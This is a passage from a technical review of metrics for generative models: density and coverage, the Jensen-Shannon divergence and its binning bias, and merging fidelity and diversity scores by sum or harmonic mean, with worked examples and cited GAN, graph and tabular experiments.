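| 10 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

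At k = 5, the 90/10 model has clearly lower coverage than a perfect one, although its true recall, measured by support, is 1. At k = 100 the difference has vanished, and coverage only shows whether a mode is present. Fox, Swarup and Adiga (2025) explain why in *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models*. The ball around a real sample counts as covered when the ratio of generated to real samples in it, excluding the one at its centre, is at least 1/k, so raising k lowers the threshold towards zero.

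This complicates the advice to let k grow with the sample size. Sykes and colleagues showed in 2025 that coverage is one end of a k-NN precision-recall curve. They set k in proportion to the square root of N, or about 100 for 10,000 samples, so that the estimated curve converges to the true one. A k that large makes sense for someone who estimates the whole curve, because the rest of the curve shows when the proportions are wrong. Someone who reports only coverage would miss those errors. Coverage is sensitive to proportions only because k is small, and Naeem and colleagues' rule happens to keep that sensitivity by choosing the smallest k that passes the threshold.

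The flat part of the curve also means that coverage can stay high when many samples are bad. Suppose that half of a model's output is noise, far from any real data, and the other half is perfect. Then r = 0.5 everywhere, and coverage is 0.87, compared with 0.97 for a perfect model. If 90% of the output is noise, coverage is still 0.38. Salvy and colleagues derive this from the exact formula by noting that a share x of bad samples has the same effect as generating only M(1 − x) samples. When they replaced a growing share of CIFAR-10 images with noise, neither coverage nor any other existing diversity measure they tried fell in proportion.

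Their replacement, Clipped Coverage, counts the generated samples in each real ball, divides by k and caps the result at 1. For a perfect model, the count follows a beta-binomial distribution with parameters M, k and N − k, so they can compute the expected score for every share of bad samples and use it to correct the raw score. A corrected score of 0.5 means that the model covers the data as well as an equal mix of real samples and noise.

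*CADMA* criticises coverage for counting a real neighbourhood as reached when it contains a single generated sample, however many real samples lie there. In the five-point example, the sample at 1.5 covers two balls by itself. *CADMA* matches generated samples to real ones, limits how many matches each neighbourhood can supply, and uses the size of the largest possible matching as a stricter coverage score. It treats the difference between ordinary coverage and this stricter score as a measure of mode dropping.

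### Density with many samples

We can treat density in the same way. Move outwards from a real sample x until the ball contains k other real samples. If there are r generated samples for every real one in the neighbourhood, the ball will contain kr of them on average. Dividing by k leaves r, so for large, equal samples

density → E_P[r] = the share of the generated data that lies in the real support.

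The second step holds because averaging q/p over P cancels p, which gives the integral of q over the region where p is positive. If all generated samples fall in that region, the integral is 1, so density tends to 1 however unevenly the samples are spread. In the 90/10 example, the average is 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1. For the model that generates only the first mode, it is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.

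A crowded region has more balls, but they are smaller. With enough data the two effects cancel, and any point well inside a smooth support lies in about k balls, whether the real data are dense or sparse there. This conflicts with part of the original case for density, in which Naeem and colleagues argue that samples get a higher density where the real data are tightly packed. A sample in the crowded middle scores higher than one at the thin edge only while the balls are too large to follow the changes in p.

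Fox and colleagues derive the same limit differently in an analysis first posted in 2024. They let k grow with the number of samples, whereas the argument above keeps it fixed. They show that density then estimates the average of q/p over the real data, which they set equal to 1. That average is the share of generated samples that fall within the real support, so it equals 1 only if all of them do.

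Their analysis also shows why density and coverage differ. Both have the form E_P[g(q/p)], as does the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q), for which g(z) = −log z. For density, g(z) = z is linear, so a surplus of samples in one place exactly offsets a shortage in another. For coverage, g is a step at the threshold, or the smooth curve 1 − (1 + z)^(−k) if k stays fixed, so a surplus doesn't make up for a shortage.

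Fox and colleagues also tested the limit in two dimensions. The real data came from a normal distribution centred on (0, 0) and the generated data from one of the same shape centred on (2, 2), so the two clouds visibly differed. Density was about 0.69 with 10,000 samples and climbed towards 1 as they increased the number to 1.5 million, although neither distribution had changed. A related measure, which counts the balls around generated samples that contain enough real samples, stayed within 0.015 of its starting value. They conclude that density can still be used to compare models at the same number of samples but becomes unreliable as that number grows.

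It is less clear how much this matters for images. The error bound that Fox and colleagues adapt for density contains the term (K/N)^(γ/d), where K is the number of neighbours, N is the number of samples, γ describes how smooth the densities are and d is the number of dimensions. With thousands of dimensions, the exponent is close to zero, so adding samples hardly reduces the bound. At 10,000 images, density is probably still far from its limit, which is the only reason it can distinguish two models whose samples all lie in the support of the real distribution.

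### Truncated faces, bedrooms and digits

Naeem and colleagues tested both measures on StyleGAN faces at different levels of truncation (ψ), using the same VGG-16 features as the precision and recall tests. As ψ increased, density fell and coverage rose, just as precision fell and recall rose. Density changed more than precision did over the same range of ψ. They count this as an advantage because it separates nearby settings more clearly. But the correct size of the change is unknown, so the test can't show whether density changes too much or precision too little.

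Salvy and colleagues computed their clipped versions of density and coverage at three truncation settings for another StyleGAN, trained on photographs of bedrooms. The results were less consistent. Both scores rose from ψ = 1 to ψ = 0.7, although truncation is expected to reduce diversity. From ψ = 0.7 to ψ = 0.5, density rose further and coverage fell.

They looked at the scores of individual real samples to find out why. Moderate truncation had moved generated samples into dense regions of the real data that the full model barely reached, and only the stronger truncation left many real samples with no generated samples nearby. The density ratio r explains this, because an untruncated model places some of its samples outside the real data, which leaves r below 1 in many places. Moving those samples inwards raises r where most of the real data are. A measure of support alone would miss that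 gain. When coverage is used to choose ψ, it may therefore be highest with some truncation.

In a last test, Naeem and colleagues trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST and truncated its random input at a magnitude of 1. They took the features from a network with random weights, which they consider more suitable for digits than one trained on photographs. The negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better, improved slightly from 41.4 to 40.2, but this doesn't show whether fidelity or diversity changed. Density barely changed, from 0.208 to 0.205, while coverage fell from 0.411 to 0.291. Truncation had made this model's digits less varied without making them more realistic.

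If k was 5, the paper's standard setting, and the large-sample formulas roughly hold, a density of 0.208 means that r averages 0.208 over the real digits. If r were the same around every real digit, coverage would be about 0.61. The measured coverage of 0.411 suggests that even the untruncated model produced some kinds of digit far more often than others. Truncation left the average r almost unchanged, so the drop in coverage to 0.291 must come mostly from r becoming even more uneven.

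## Jensen-Shannon distance: one bounded number for the whole mismatch

Precision and recall come as a pair, and so do density and coverage, because a model can fail in two ways. The Jensen-Shannon distance replaces the pair with a single number, which is 0 when the real and generated distributions are equal and reaches a fixed maximum when they do not overlap. It can therefore rank models, but it doesn't show which of the two failures a model has.

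### A comparison with the midpoint

The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(P‖Q) is infinite as soon as a model misses something that the data contain. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing both distributions with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

M is the average of P and Q, so P/M and Q/M never exceed 2 and neither KL term can exceed log 2. Swapping P and Q doesn't change the distance.

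The divergence is also the average amount of information that a sample gives about its source when a fair coin toss decides whether to draw a real or a generated one. The sample gives no information if the two distributions are equal, and one bit, enough to identify the source with certainty, if they don't overlap.

The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Taking the root makes it satisfy the triangle inequality, which means a detour through a third distribution is never shorter than the direct route. Suppose one distribution produces only A, another produces only B, and a third produces each half the time. The divergence between the first two is 1 bit, but each is only 0.311 bits from the third, so the detour totals 0.623 bits. With square roots, the direct route is 1 and the detour is 1.116.

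The same mismatch can appear in print as any of four numbers, depending on whether a paper takes the root and whether it uses natural logarithms (nats) or base 2 (bits):

| Quantity | Maximum | Only A against the even split |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence in nats | 0.693 | 0.216 |
| Divergence in bits | 1 | 0.311 |
| Distance, natural logarithms | 0.833 | 0.465 |
| Distance, base-2 logarithms | 1 | 0.558 |

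All four are in use. *Accelerating Redshift-Conditioned Galaxy Image Synthesis with One-step Generative Modeling* (2026) reports divergences and states that they are in bits. SciPy, a standard Python library for scientific computing, computes the distance with natural logarithms unless the user specifies another base. Sometimes the label isn't enough to identify the scale. *Evaluating Generative Adversarial Networks on Explicitly Parameterized Distributions* (2018) has a table of "Jensen-Shannon divergence" with values up to 1.94, above every maximum listed here, so they must have been scaled or summed in some further way. Taking the square root also makes small mismatches look larger, since a divergence of 0.01 becomes a distance of 0.1.

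### Why the training loss of a GAN is not this score

In the original GAN of Goodfellow and colleagues, the discriminator maximises E_P[log D(x)] + E_Q[log(1 − D(x))] and the generator minimises the same quantity. Putting in the best possible discriminator, D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), and using p + q = 2m, where m is the density of M, gives

KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M) − 2 log 2 = 2 JS(P, Q) − log 4.

With a perfect discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Lin, Khetan and colleagues (2017), in *PacGAN*, call the loss used in training a surrogate, because the discriminator is a network of limited size and the averages come from a finite number of samples. A limited discriminator misses some of the differences between P and Q, so the implied divergence is too low. If the discriminator memorises its training samples and is judged on them, the implied divergence can rise to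 the maximum even for a perfect model. Each GAN also has its own discriminator, so the losses of two GANs aren't comparable.

Most GANs train the generator to minimise −log D instead of this loss, which gives almost no gradient when the discriminator confidently rejects every generated sample. Eide, Solberg and Kåsen (2020), in *Sample Weighting as an Explanation for Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*, cite a proof that the −log D version follows KL(Q‖P) − 2 JS(P, Q). The Jensen-Shannon term has a minus sign, so lowering the −log D loss can raise the divergence.

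Eide and colleagues trace mode dropping to the weight that each loss gives to individual samples. A generated sample's influence on the update is proportional to D in the original loss and to 1 − D in the replacement. D is low on a mode that the model overproduces, so under the replacement that mode's samples are both more numerous and individually more influential, and underproduced modes gradually disappear. When Eide and colleagues kept the original weights and only enlarged the gradient of the whole batch, the model covered the modes of MNIST and CIFAR-10 better. This fits the view in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that the training procedure causes mode dropping. In the tutorial, Goodfellow also gives up the older belief that GANs make sharp images because they minimise the Jensen-Shannon divergence, since GANs that minimise KL(P‖Q) make sharp images too.

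A score must use the same estimation method for every model and samples held out from training. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017), for example, estimates the divergence between generated digits and the MNIST test set.

### Turning samples into bins

The formula requires probabilities, but the evaluator has only samples. The evaluator can estimate the two densities by placing a small bell curve on every sample, but Borji warns that this takes a very large number of samples even for 6-by-6-pixel image patches. Most evaluators therefore sort the samples into bins and compare the share of each set that falls into each bin.

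For tables, people usually compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence one column at a time. *A Survey on Deep Learning Approaches for Tabular Data Generation* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2025) lists it as a common measure for columns with a few discrete values, such as blood type. For continuous columns, the survey cites tests in which the divergence was unstable, especially when the real and synthetic values did not overlap. Part of the problem is that the formula ignores how far apart two bins are. If every real patient is 40 and every synthetic one is 41, one-year bins give the maximum of 1 bit, the same as if every synthetic patient were 90. With ten-year bins starting at 40, ages 40 and 41 fall in the same bin and the divergence is 0.

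Scoring columns separately also misses the dependence between them. Suppose a table has two yes-or-no columns that always agree in the real data, with half the rows yes-yes and half no-no. A generator that fills in each column with an independent coin toss matches the distribution of each column, so its average divergence is 0, but its divergence on whole rows is 0.311 bits. A generator that produces half yes-no rows and half no-yes rows also scores 0 column by column, but none of its rows occurs in the real data, so its divergence on whole rows is 1 bit, the maximum. Stoian and colleagues list separate measures for pairs of columns, such as differences in correlation. Distances such as those reported for SurvivalGAN, a generator of patient survival records, would also miss this dependence if they come from single columns.

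A grid doesn't work for images, because they have so many pixels that nearly every cell would be empty. In *On GANs and GMMs*, Richardson and Weiss (2018) instead run k-means directly on the pixels of the training images and use the K clusters as bins. Each generated image goes into the bin with the nearest centre. Their main score is the share of bins in which the real and generated proportions differ significantly at the 5% level, so a perfect model should score about 0.05. Their code also computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the same proportions.

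Neither score measures differences inside a bin. Richardson and Weiss compared GANs with a mixture of normal distributions, a much simpler model that makes blurry faces. On a sharpness scale where real faces score −3.4, a GAN called WGAN-GP scored −3.9 and the mixture −5.4. But with 100 bins, only 21% of the mixture's bins differed significantly from the data, compared with 42% for WGAN-GP and 94% for BEGAN, another GAN. When a second network made the mixture's faces nearly as sharp as real ones, at −3.5, the share of differing bins rose from 21% to 34%. Richardson and Weiss conclude that the mixture captures the distribution better than the GANs do. That is a fair conclusion about proportions in pixel space, but it doesn't account for the blur, which a viewer would notice first.

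Merging outcomes into bins can lower the divergence between two distributions but never raise it. *gans n gmms*, the code page of Richardson and Weiss, reports a value of 0.016 for MNIST digits with every 9 removed, whereas ten bins that separated the digits perfectly would give about 0.036 nats. The page's bins evidently mix many 9s with other digits that have similar pixels.

The score also depends on the space in which it is computed. In *Latent Style-based Quantum GAN for high-quality Image Generation*, Chang, Thanasilp and colleagues (2024) trained GANs to produce short feature vectors, which a decoder then turned into images, and computed the divergence over k-means bins at both stages. On the MNIST feature vectors, one of their quantum generators had a clear lead, scoring 0.0079 against 0.0118 for an ordinary one. On the decoded images, they scored 0.0163 and 0.0156, a difference well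 within the variation between runs.

If the data have class labels, a classifier can supply the bins. Eide and colleagues label each generated digit with a pretrained network and compare the class frequencies with those of the dataset. Their modified GAN made 45% ones and between 3% and 12% of every other digit, with a reported divergence of 0.15. The rounded frequencies give about 0.14 in bits or 0.10 in nats, so the reported figure must be in bits. The GAN with the usual loss made 75% ones, 15% sevens, 10% nines and nothing else, which works out to about 0.56 bits. In some of their other MNIST runs, two training methods had similar FIDs but clearly different class frequencies, so the measure can detect differences that FID largely misses.

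However, a classifier with ten outputs assigns one of ten digits to any image, even pure noise. The distance compares only the proportions of these labels, so a generator of noise scores 0 if the classifier happens to label a tenth of its images as each digit, and so does a generator that repeats one picture per digit.

### Identical distributions score above zero

Binning lowers the true divergence, but limited samples push the estimate up. Suppose that the real and generated data have the same distribution, with probability π_i in bin i, and that the evaluator draws N samples of each. By chance, the observed shares p̂_i and q̂_i differ slightly. For small differences, expanding the logarithms in the definition gives

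JS ≈ ⅛ Σ (p̂_i − q̂_i)²/π_i.

Each share has a variance of π_i(1 − π_i)/N, and the two sets are independent, so the expected squared difference is 2π_i(1 − π_i)/N. Dividing by π_i and adding up the K bins leaves 2(K − 1)/N, since the probabilities sum to 1. The expected divergence is therefore

E[JS] ≈ (K − 1)/(4N) nats.

With 100 bins and 1,000 samples on each side, this is 0.025 nats or 0.036 bits, which gives a distance of about 0.19 even though both sets of samples come from the same distribution. A reader who knows only that the scale runs from 0 to 1 might mistake that for a noticeable flaw. With 10,000 samples on each side, the distance is about 0.02 for 10 bins, 0.06 for 100 and 0.19 for 1,000. Because the distance is the square root of the divergence, halving it takes four times as many samples.

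The value also varies between draws. With 100 bins and 1,000 samples, the standard deviation of the divergence is about 0.005 bits, so two models that differ by less than that are effectively tied. If the sets have different sizes N and M, the expected divergence is (K − 1)/8 × (1/N + 1/M). Richardson and Weiss's page shows such a floor in practice. A random part of the MNIST training data scored 0.0014 against the rest, and the official test set, which contains digits written by other people, scored 0.0041.

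No choice of bins avoids both hiding real differences and creating false ones. With a single bin, every model scores 0. With bins so narrow that none contains more than one sample, two sets from the same continuous distribution share no occupied bins and get the maximum distance. *Calomplification* (2022), which evaluates simulated particle showers, sets the bins at quantiles of held-out data and notes that the estimate converges only if the number of bins, the number of samples and the number of showers per bin all grow. It also repeats the estimate on five independent sets to measure the estimate's uncertainty.

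Subtracting (K − 1)/(4N) from a model's divergence is only a rough correction, because the bias shrinks as the distributions move apart and disappears when they share no bins. As with precision and recall, it is safer to compare the model's score with that of one set of real samples against another, using the same bins and set sizes. Evaluators who publish this real-data score along with K and N make their distances much easier to interpret.

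### A weighted precision-recall curve

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is a weighted sum along the precision-recall curve. On that curve, precision is α(λ) = Σ min(λP(x), Q(x)) and recall is β(λ) = α(λ)/λ. A perfect model has α(λ) = min(1, λ). In *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows*, Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023) study the shortfall from that ideal, min(1, λ) − α(λ), which they call the precision-recall divergence.

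They prove that every f-divergence is a weighted integral of these shortfalls. An f-divergence is any measure of the form Σ Q(x) f(P(x)/Q(x)), where f is convex and f(1) = 0, and the weight at λ is f″(1/λ)/λ³. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

f(u) = ½[u log u − (1 + u) log((1 + u)/2)],

so f″(u) = 1/(2u(1 + u)). Substituting u = 1/λ gives a weight of 1/(2λ(1 + λ)), and therefore, in nats,

JS(P, Q) = ∫₀^∞ [min(1, λ) − α(λ)] / (2λ(1 + λ)) dλ.

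The weight looks lopsided, but only because λ is a ratio. Below λ = 1 the shortfall equals λ(1 − β(λ)), which is a loss of recall, and above λ = 1 it equals 1 − α(λ), a loss of precision. Replacing λ by 1/λ in the lower part turns the formula into

JS(P, Q) = ∫₁^∞ {[1 − α(λ)] + [1 − β(1/λ)]} / (2λ(1 + λ)) dλ.

A loss of precision at λ counts as much as the same loss of recall at 1/λ. If precision and recall are both zero, the integral is log 2, its maximum.

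Half of the weight lies where precision and recall differ by a factor of less than about 2.4, and about 14% lies where they differ by a factor of more than 10. The Jensen-Shannon divergence therefore depends mostly on the middle of the curve, while support-based precision and recall are its two ends. As a result, the divergence is also sensitive to modes that are present in the wrong proportions. In the earlier example, where the data are split 50/50 and the samples 90/10, density and both support-based scores are 1 in the large-sample limit, while the divergence is 0.147 bits.

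The two Kullback-Leibler divergences weight the same shortfalls differently. For KL(P‖Q), Verine and colleagues obtain a weight of 1/λ², which grows so fast near zero that one missed mode makes the integral infinite. For KL(Q‖P), the weight is 1/λ, which falls so slowly at large λ that the integral is infinite when the model produces a mode absent from the data. The Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite in both cases.

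The Jensen-Shannon distance has fixed weights, but a user may care more about one failure than the other. Verine and colleagues therefore train models to minimise the shortfall at a single λ chosen by the user. *Training Normalizing Flows with the Precision-Recall Divergence* (2023) applies this approach to normalizing flows, a type of model with a computable likelihood. On CIFAR-10, a BigGAN with the usual training had a k-NN precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.66. Training at λ = 0.1 gave a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.75, while λ = 20 gave 0.90 and 0.22. The control is imperfect, since precision at λ = 10 was only 0.84, lower than with the usual training. Still, recall can differ greatly depending on which point on the curve the user chooses.

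### Opposite failures with the same score

Because Jensen-Shannon distance weights the real and generated distributions equally, two generators with opposite failures can get the same score. Suppose the real data fall evenly into two bins, A and B. The first generator produces only A. The second spreads its samples evenly over A, B, C and D, so half of them fall in bins that contain no real data. Both generators are the same Jensen-Shannon distance from the real data.

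For the first generator, M gives A a probability of ¾ and B a probability of ¼. KL(Q‖M) is log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits, and KL(P‖M) is ½ log₂(2/3) + ½ log₂ 2, or 0.208 bits. Their average is 0.311. For the second generator, M is ⅜ on A and B and ⅛ on C and D. Now KL(P‖M) is 0.415 and KL(Q‖M) is 0.208, so the average is the same. The other measures, with large-sample values for density and coverage, distinguish the two:

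| Score | Makes only A | Spreads over A, B, C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recall | 0.5 | 1 |
| Density | 1 | 0.5 |
| Coverage, k = 5 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, bits | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance, base 2 | 0.558 | 0.558 |

The integral splits the 0.311 into lost recall and lost precision. For the generator that makes only A, about 80% is lost recall. The rest is lost precision in the middle of the curve, because this generator makes A twice as often as it should. For the other generator, the percentages are reversed.

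The Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore hard to classify as a measure of either fidelity or diversity, though both labels are common. Stoian and colleagues class it under fidelity and put coverage under diversity, while Chang and colleagues write that a lower divergence means more diverse images. In the example, the second generator has twice the recall of the first but exactly the same divergence. The divergence can fall because of better samples, more variety or better proportions, and identifying the cause requires another measure.

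Two models can also get the same score without being mirror images of each other. Lin and colleagues take real data that are uniform between 0 and 1. One generator is uniform between 0.4 and 1, so it misses the lowest 40% of the data. The other produces values across the whole range, but its probability density is 0.285 below 0.778 and about 3.51 above it. Both have a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.164 nats from the real data. Lin and colleagues describe the first as extreme mode collapse and the second as a more balanced deviation.

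That judgement depends on which part of the curve matters. Support-based recall is 0.6 for the first generator and 1 for the second. But at λ = 1, precision and recall are both 0.6 for the first and only 0.44 for the second, because the second puts 78% of its samples into 22% of the range. The curves cross, and their shortfalls have the same sum under the Jensen-Shannon weights. Someone who needs every kind of sample at least occasionally would choose the second, while someone who needs roughly correct frequencies might well choose the first.

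In another of their examples, the Jensen-Shannon divergence distinguishes two generators that total variation distance does not. One never produces the lowest fifth of the same uniform data, and the other has a density of 0.6 on the lower half and 1.4 on the upper half. Both have a total variation distance of 0.2 from the data, since that distance depends only on the point at λ = 1. Their Jensen-Shannon divergences are 0.075 and 0.021 nats, so the divergence is more than three times as large for the missing region as for the uneven proportions.

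Lin and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish the two generators in the first example, which both have a divergence of 0.164 nats. They give the discriminator several samples at once, all real or all generated, because a lack of variety is easier to notice in a group than in a single sample. For pairs of samples, the divergence rises to about 0.300 nats for the generator with the missing region and 0.279 for the other, and Lin and colleagues show that the gap widens in larger groups. They prove that grouping penalises mode collapse for the total variation distance. For the Jensen-Shannon divergence they prove only loose bounds, so the evidence there is this example and their experiments, in which grouping samples reduced mode collapse.

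## Adding the two numbers or taking their harmonic mean

A pair of scores settles the choice between two models only if one of them is better on both. Many authors therefore merge the pair when they pick a snapshot from a training run, tune settings such as the learning rate or rank models by different teams. With f for the fidelity measure and d for its diversity partner, the two usual rules are

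sum score = f + d,

harmonic-mean score = 2fd/(f + d).

Papers often call the harmonic mean F1. It has the same form as the F-scores of the precision-recall curve with b = 1, but uses a single pair of k-NN scores instead of the best point on a curve.

### What each rule trades

If we plot f against d, models with the same sum lie on a straight line, along which a gain of 0.1 in precision always makes up for a loss of 0.1 in recall. Models with the same harmonic mean c lie on a hyperbola,

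(f − c/2)(d − c/2) = c²/4.

The hyperbola never reaches f = c/2 or d = c/2, so each measure must be more than half the merged score, c. If neither can exceed 1, the smaller one must be at least c/(2 − c). A harmonic mean of 0.60 therefore requires at least 0.43 on each measure, while a sum of 1.20 allows one to be as low as 0.20.

Staying on the hyperbola after a small loss in d requires a gain in f that is (f/d)² times as large. When the two measures are equal, this rate is 1, the same as for the sum. At a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.35, it is about 7.4, so a loss of 0.01 in recall would require a gain of 0.074 in precision, but precision can rise by only 0.05 before it reaches 1.

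The two rules can put the same models in opposite orders:

| Model | Precision | Recall | Sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.35 | 1.30 | 0.51 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

### When the rules must agree

Write S for the sum and g for the gap f − d. Since 4fd = S² − g²,

harmonic mean = S/2 − g²/(2S).

The first term is the ordinary average and the second is a penalty for imbalance. Model A has an average of 0.65 and a penalty of 0.14, and model B has no penalty. The two rules can disagree only when the model with the larger sum also has the wider gap between its two scores. Even then, they agree if one model is better on both measures.

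Suppose the lopsided model's two scores have sum S₁ and differ by g, and a perfectly balanced model's scores have a smaller sum S₂. The balanced model has the higher harmonic mean if g² > S₁(S₁ − S₂). With sums of 1.30 and 1.20, this happens when the gap g exceeds about 0.36. Model A's gap is 0.60, so it has the lower harmonic mean.

The two rules leave little room for disagreement about very good models. If both measures are at most 1 and their sum is 1.70, the harmonic mean is between 0.82 and 0.85. If the sum is 1.20, it can range from 0.33 to 0.60. The StyleGAN snapshots that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues measured had precisions around 0.7 and recalls around 0.4, so the choice of rule can matter for real image generators.

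### Density has no ceiling at 1

Precision and recall have the same range, but density and coverage do not. With k = 5 and large samples, a perfect model has an expected density of 1 and an expected coverage of 0.969, so their sum is 1.969 and their harmonic mean is 0.984. Higher scores are possible because density can go far above 1. Park and Kim (2023), in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models*, point out that density's upper limit is N/k, or 10,000 for 50,000 real samples and k = 5.

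They also compared two 64-dimensional normal distributions with the same centre. When the generated data had only a fifth of the variance of the real data, density rose to nearly 1,000 and coverage stayed at 1. The sum is then about 1,000 and the harmonic mean about 2, so a model that produces only samples near the centre scores higher than a perfect one under both rules. The harmonic mean inflates the score less because it is always less than twice the coverage, while the sum has no upper limit.

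Trained models show a milder form of this. Park and Kim report density and coverage for nine combinations of image generator and dataset. The densities range from 1.52 to 2.48, and all nine harmonic means are above 1. At a density of 2.48, a coverage of 0.61 is enough to match the harmonic mean of a perfect model. Density cannot exceed 1 in the large-sample limit, so the excess comes from balls that are too large to follow the real data closely.

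Authors disagree about whether a density above 1 is good. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026), which concerns models of human behaviour for training robots, treats higher density as better and notes only that it can exceed 1. Salvy and colleagues found that their corrected density exceeded 1 for the image generator DiT-XL-2 when they used guidance, which steers samples towards typical examples of a class. They interpret a score above 1 as a sign that the model targets only the dense parts of the real data, often at the cost of coverage, and they cap the score at 1. One could also cap ordinary density at 1 before combining it with coverage.

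A cap doesn't put the two measures on the same scale, however. The previous section's two generators with opposite failures have the same precision and recall with the values swapped, so they tie under both rules. Density and coverage separate them:

| Model, k = 5 | Density | Coverage | Sum | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0.97 | 1.97 | 0.98 |
| Makes only half of the data | 1 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.66 |
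| Half of its samples invented | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1.37 | 0.63 |

Invented samples lower both density and coverage, while a missing mode lowers only coverage. A score that combines density and coverage therefore counts part of the fidelity loss twice.

### A test on graph generators

In *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, Thompson, Knyazev and colleagues (2022) tested the harmonic mean of precision and recall and that of density and coverage. A graph here is a set of nodes joined by edges, which can represent a molecule or a social network. People can't judge generated graphs at a glance as they can faces, and researchers usually reported several statistics that could rank the generators differently. Thompson and colleagues wanted a single score that would work for any kind of graph.

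They turned each graph into a vector using a neural network with random weights, and set k to 5 for all four measures. They used six datasets of 100 to 1,000 graphs, 20 network designs and ten random seeds. In each test they damaged a set of real graphs step by step and calculated the rank correlation between the damage and the change in the score. A correlation of 1 means the score got worse at every step.

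There were two tests of fidelity. One replaced a growing share of the graphs with random ones that had the same number of nodes and a similar share of edges. The other reconnected a growing share of the edges at random. For diversity, the researchers first grouped the graphs into clusters. They then either replaced every graph in a cluster with the cluster's central graph, or deleted whole clusters and filled the gap with copies from those that remained. The average correlations were:

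| Score | Fidelity tests | Diversity tests |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.82 | −0.25 |
| Recall | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Density | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| Coverage | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Harmonic mean of density and coverage | 0.95 | 0.86 |

Merging precision and recall worked well. Their harmonic mean matched recall at tracking lost diversity and beat both measures at tracking lost fidelity. The case for merging density and coverage is weaker. Coverage alone had correlations of 0.91 and 0.95, and adding density raised the first slightly but lowered the second by more. Density tends to rise when clusters disappear, which offsets part of the fall in coverage. On one dataset of tree-like graphs, the correlation for diversity was 0.86 for coverage alone and 0.61 for the harmonic mean. Merged density and coverage did better than merged precision and recall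 on fidelity, but almost entirely because of one dataset, where precision barely changed with the damage.

A third experiment measured how many graphs each score needed to reliably rate two sets of real graphs as more alike than a real set and a random one. Both harmonic means and all four of their components needed seven, probably the smallest number tried, since k = 5 requires at least six graphs in a set. The best overall score in the study needed 42. It was a version of the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the average similarity within and between two sets. Thompson and colleagues therefore recommend that score for samples of at least 42 graphs, and the harmonic mean of precision and recall for smaller samples or when the discrepancy takes too long to compute.

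These correlations measure only whether a score moves in the right direction. They don't show whether it correctly weights a loss of fidelity against a loss of diversity, and the sum and the harmonic mean differ in that weighting. The study did not test the sum.

It did apply both harmonic means to trained models. On grid-shaped graphs, it scored a generator called GraphRNN after a third, two thirds and all of its training:

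| Graphs compared with real ones | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | Harmonic mean of density and coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Real graphs, one half against the other | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| GraphRNN, one third of training | 0.953 | 0.878 |
| GraphRNN, two thirds of training | 0.912 | 0.942 |
| GraphRNN, full training | 0.919 | 0.896 |
| GRAN, another generator, full training | 1.000 | 1.073 |
| Random graphs | 0.669 | 0.890 |

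A developer would keep the first GraphRNN snapshot based on one score and the second based on the other. The harmonic mean of density and coverage was higher for GRAN than for real data, and higher for random graphs than for one of the GraphRNN snapshots. The generated graphs were compared with only 20 real ones, so small differences mean little. The features also affect the scores, since random graphs scored 0 on both measures when the network that extracted the features had been trained to classify graphs. On protein graphs, the two harmonic means ranked four GRAN snapshots in the same order.

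### Who else merges the pair

In *Graph Generative Models Evaluation with Masked Autoencoder*, Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) repeated the design of Thompson and colleagues with features from a network trained to fill in hidden parts of graphs. They also used the harmonic mean of precision and recall and that of density and coverage. None of the three feature networks they compared was best on every score, and they warn that the scores are generally not interchangeable.

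Bouayed, Deslauriers-Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Heavy-Tailed Class-Conditional Priors for Long-Tailed Generative Modeling*, used the harmonic mean to evaluate models on image datasets with some very rare classes. They computed it from precision and recall for each class separately, with k = 3, because they wanted a balanced score and considered FID too biased for small classes. On CIFAR-100 photographs, an ordinary variational autoencoder that took the class as an input often had high precision and almost no recall. Their own model had slightly lower precision but kept some recall, and its harmonic mean was higher. The harmonic mean suits this study because the failure they cared about was a model losing nearly all variety within a class. For a model with a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.02, the harmonic mean is 0.04, while the sum is 0.92.

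Beckham, Piché and colleagues (2022) used the plain sum of density and coverage, with k = 3, in *Exploring validation metrics for offline model-based optimisation with diffusion models*. Their models proposed designs, such as body shapes for a walking robot, that were meant to outperform every design in the training data. The sum was one of five scores they used to decide when to stop training and which settings to keep. They then checked how well each score predicted the actual performance of the 128 most promising designs, or a simulated estimate of it where they had no exact test.

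The sum did not do well on any of the four datasets. Beckham and colleagues could not explain why, and suggested weighted sums, which they had not tried because of the computation required. Adding the two numbers may not be the problem. Beckham and colleagues did not test density and coverage separately, and a score that compares whole sets of designs may be a poor guide to the best 128. But the Fréchet distance, which also compares whole sets and used the same features, was the best of the five scores in two of the seven comparisons.

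### The case against merging

Combining precision and recall into one number brings back the problem with FID that they were introduced to solve. A model with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.35 has the same sum and harmonic mean as one with the values swapped, although the first needs more varied samples and the second needs more realistic ones.

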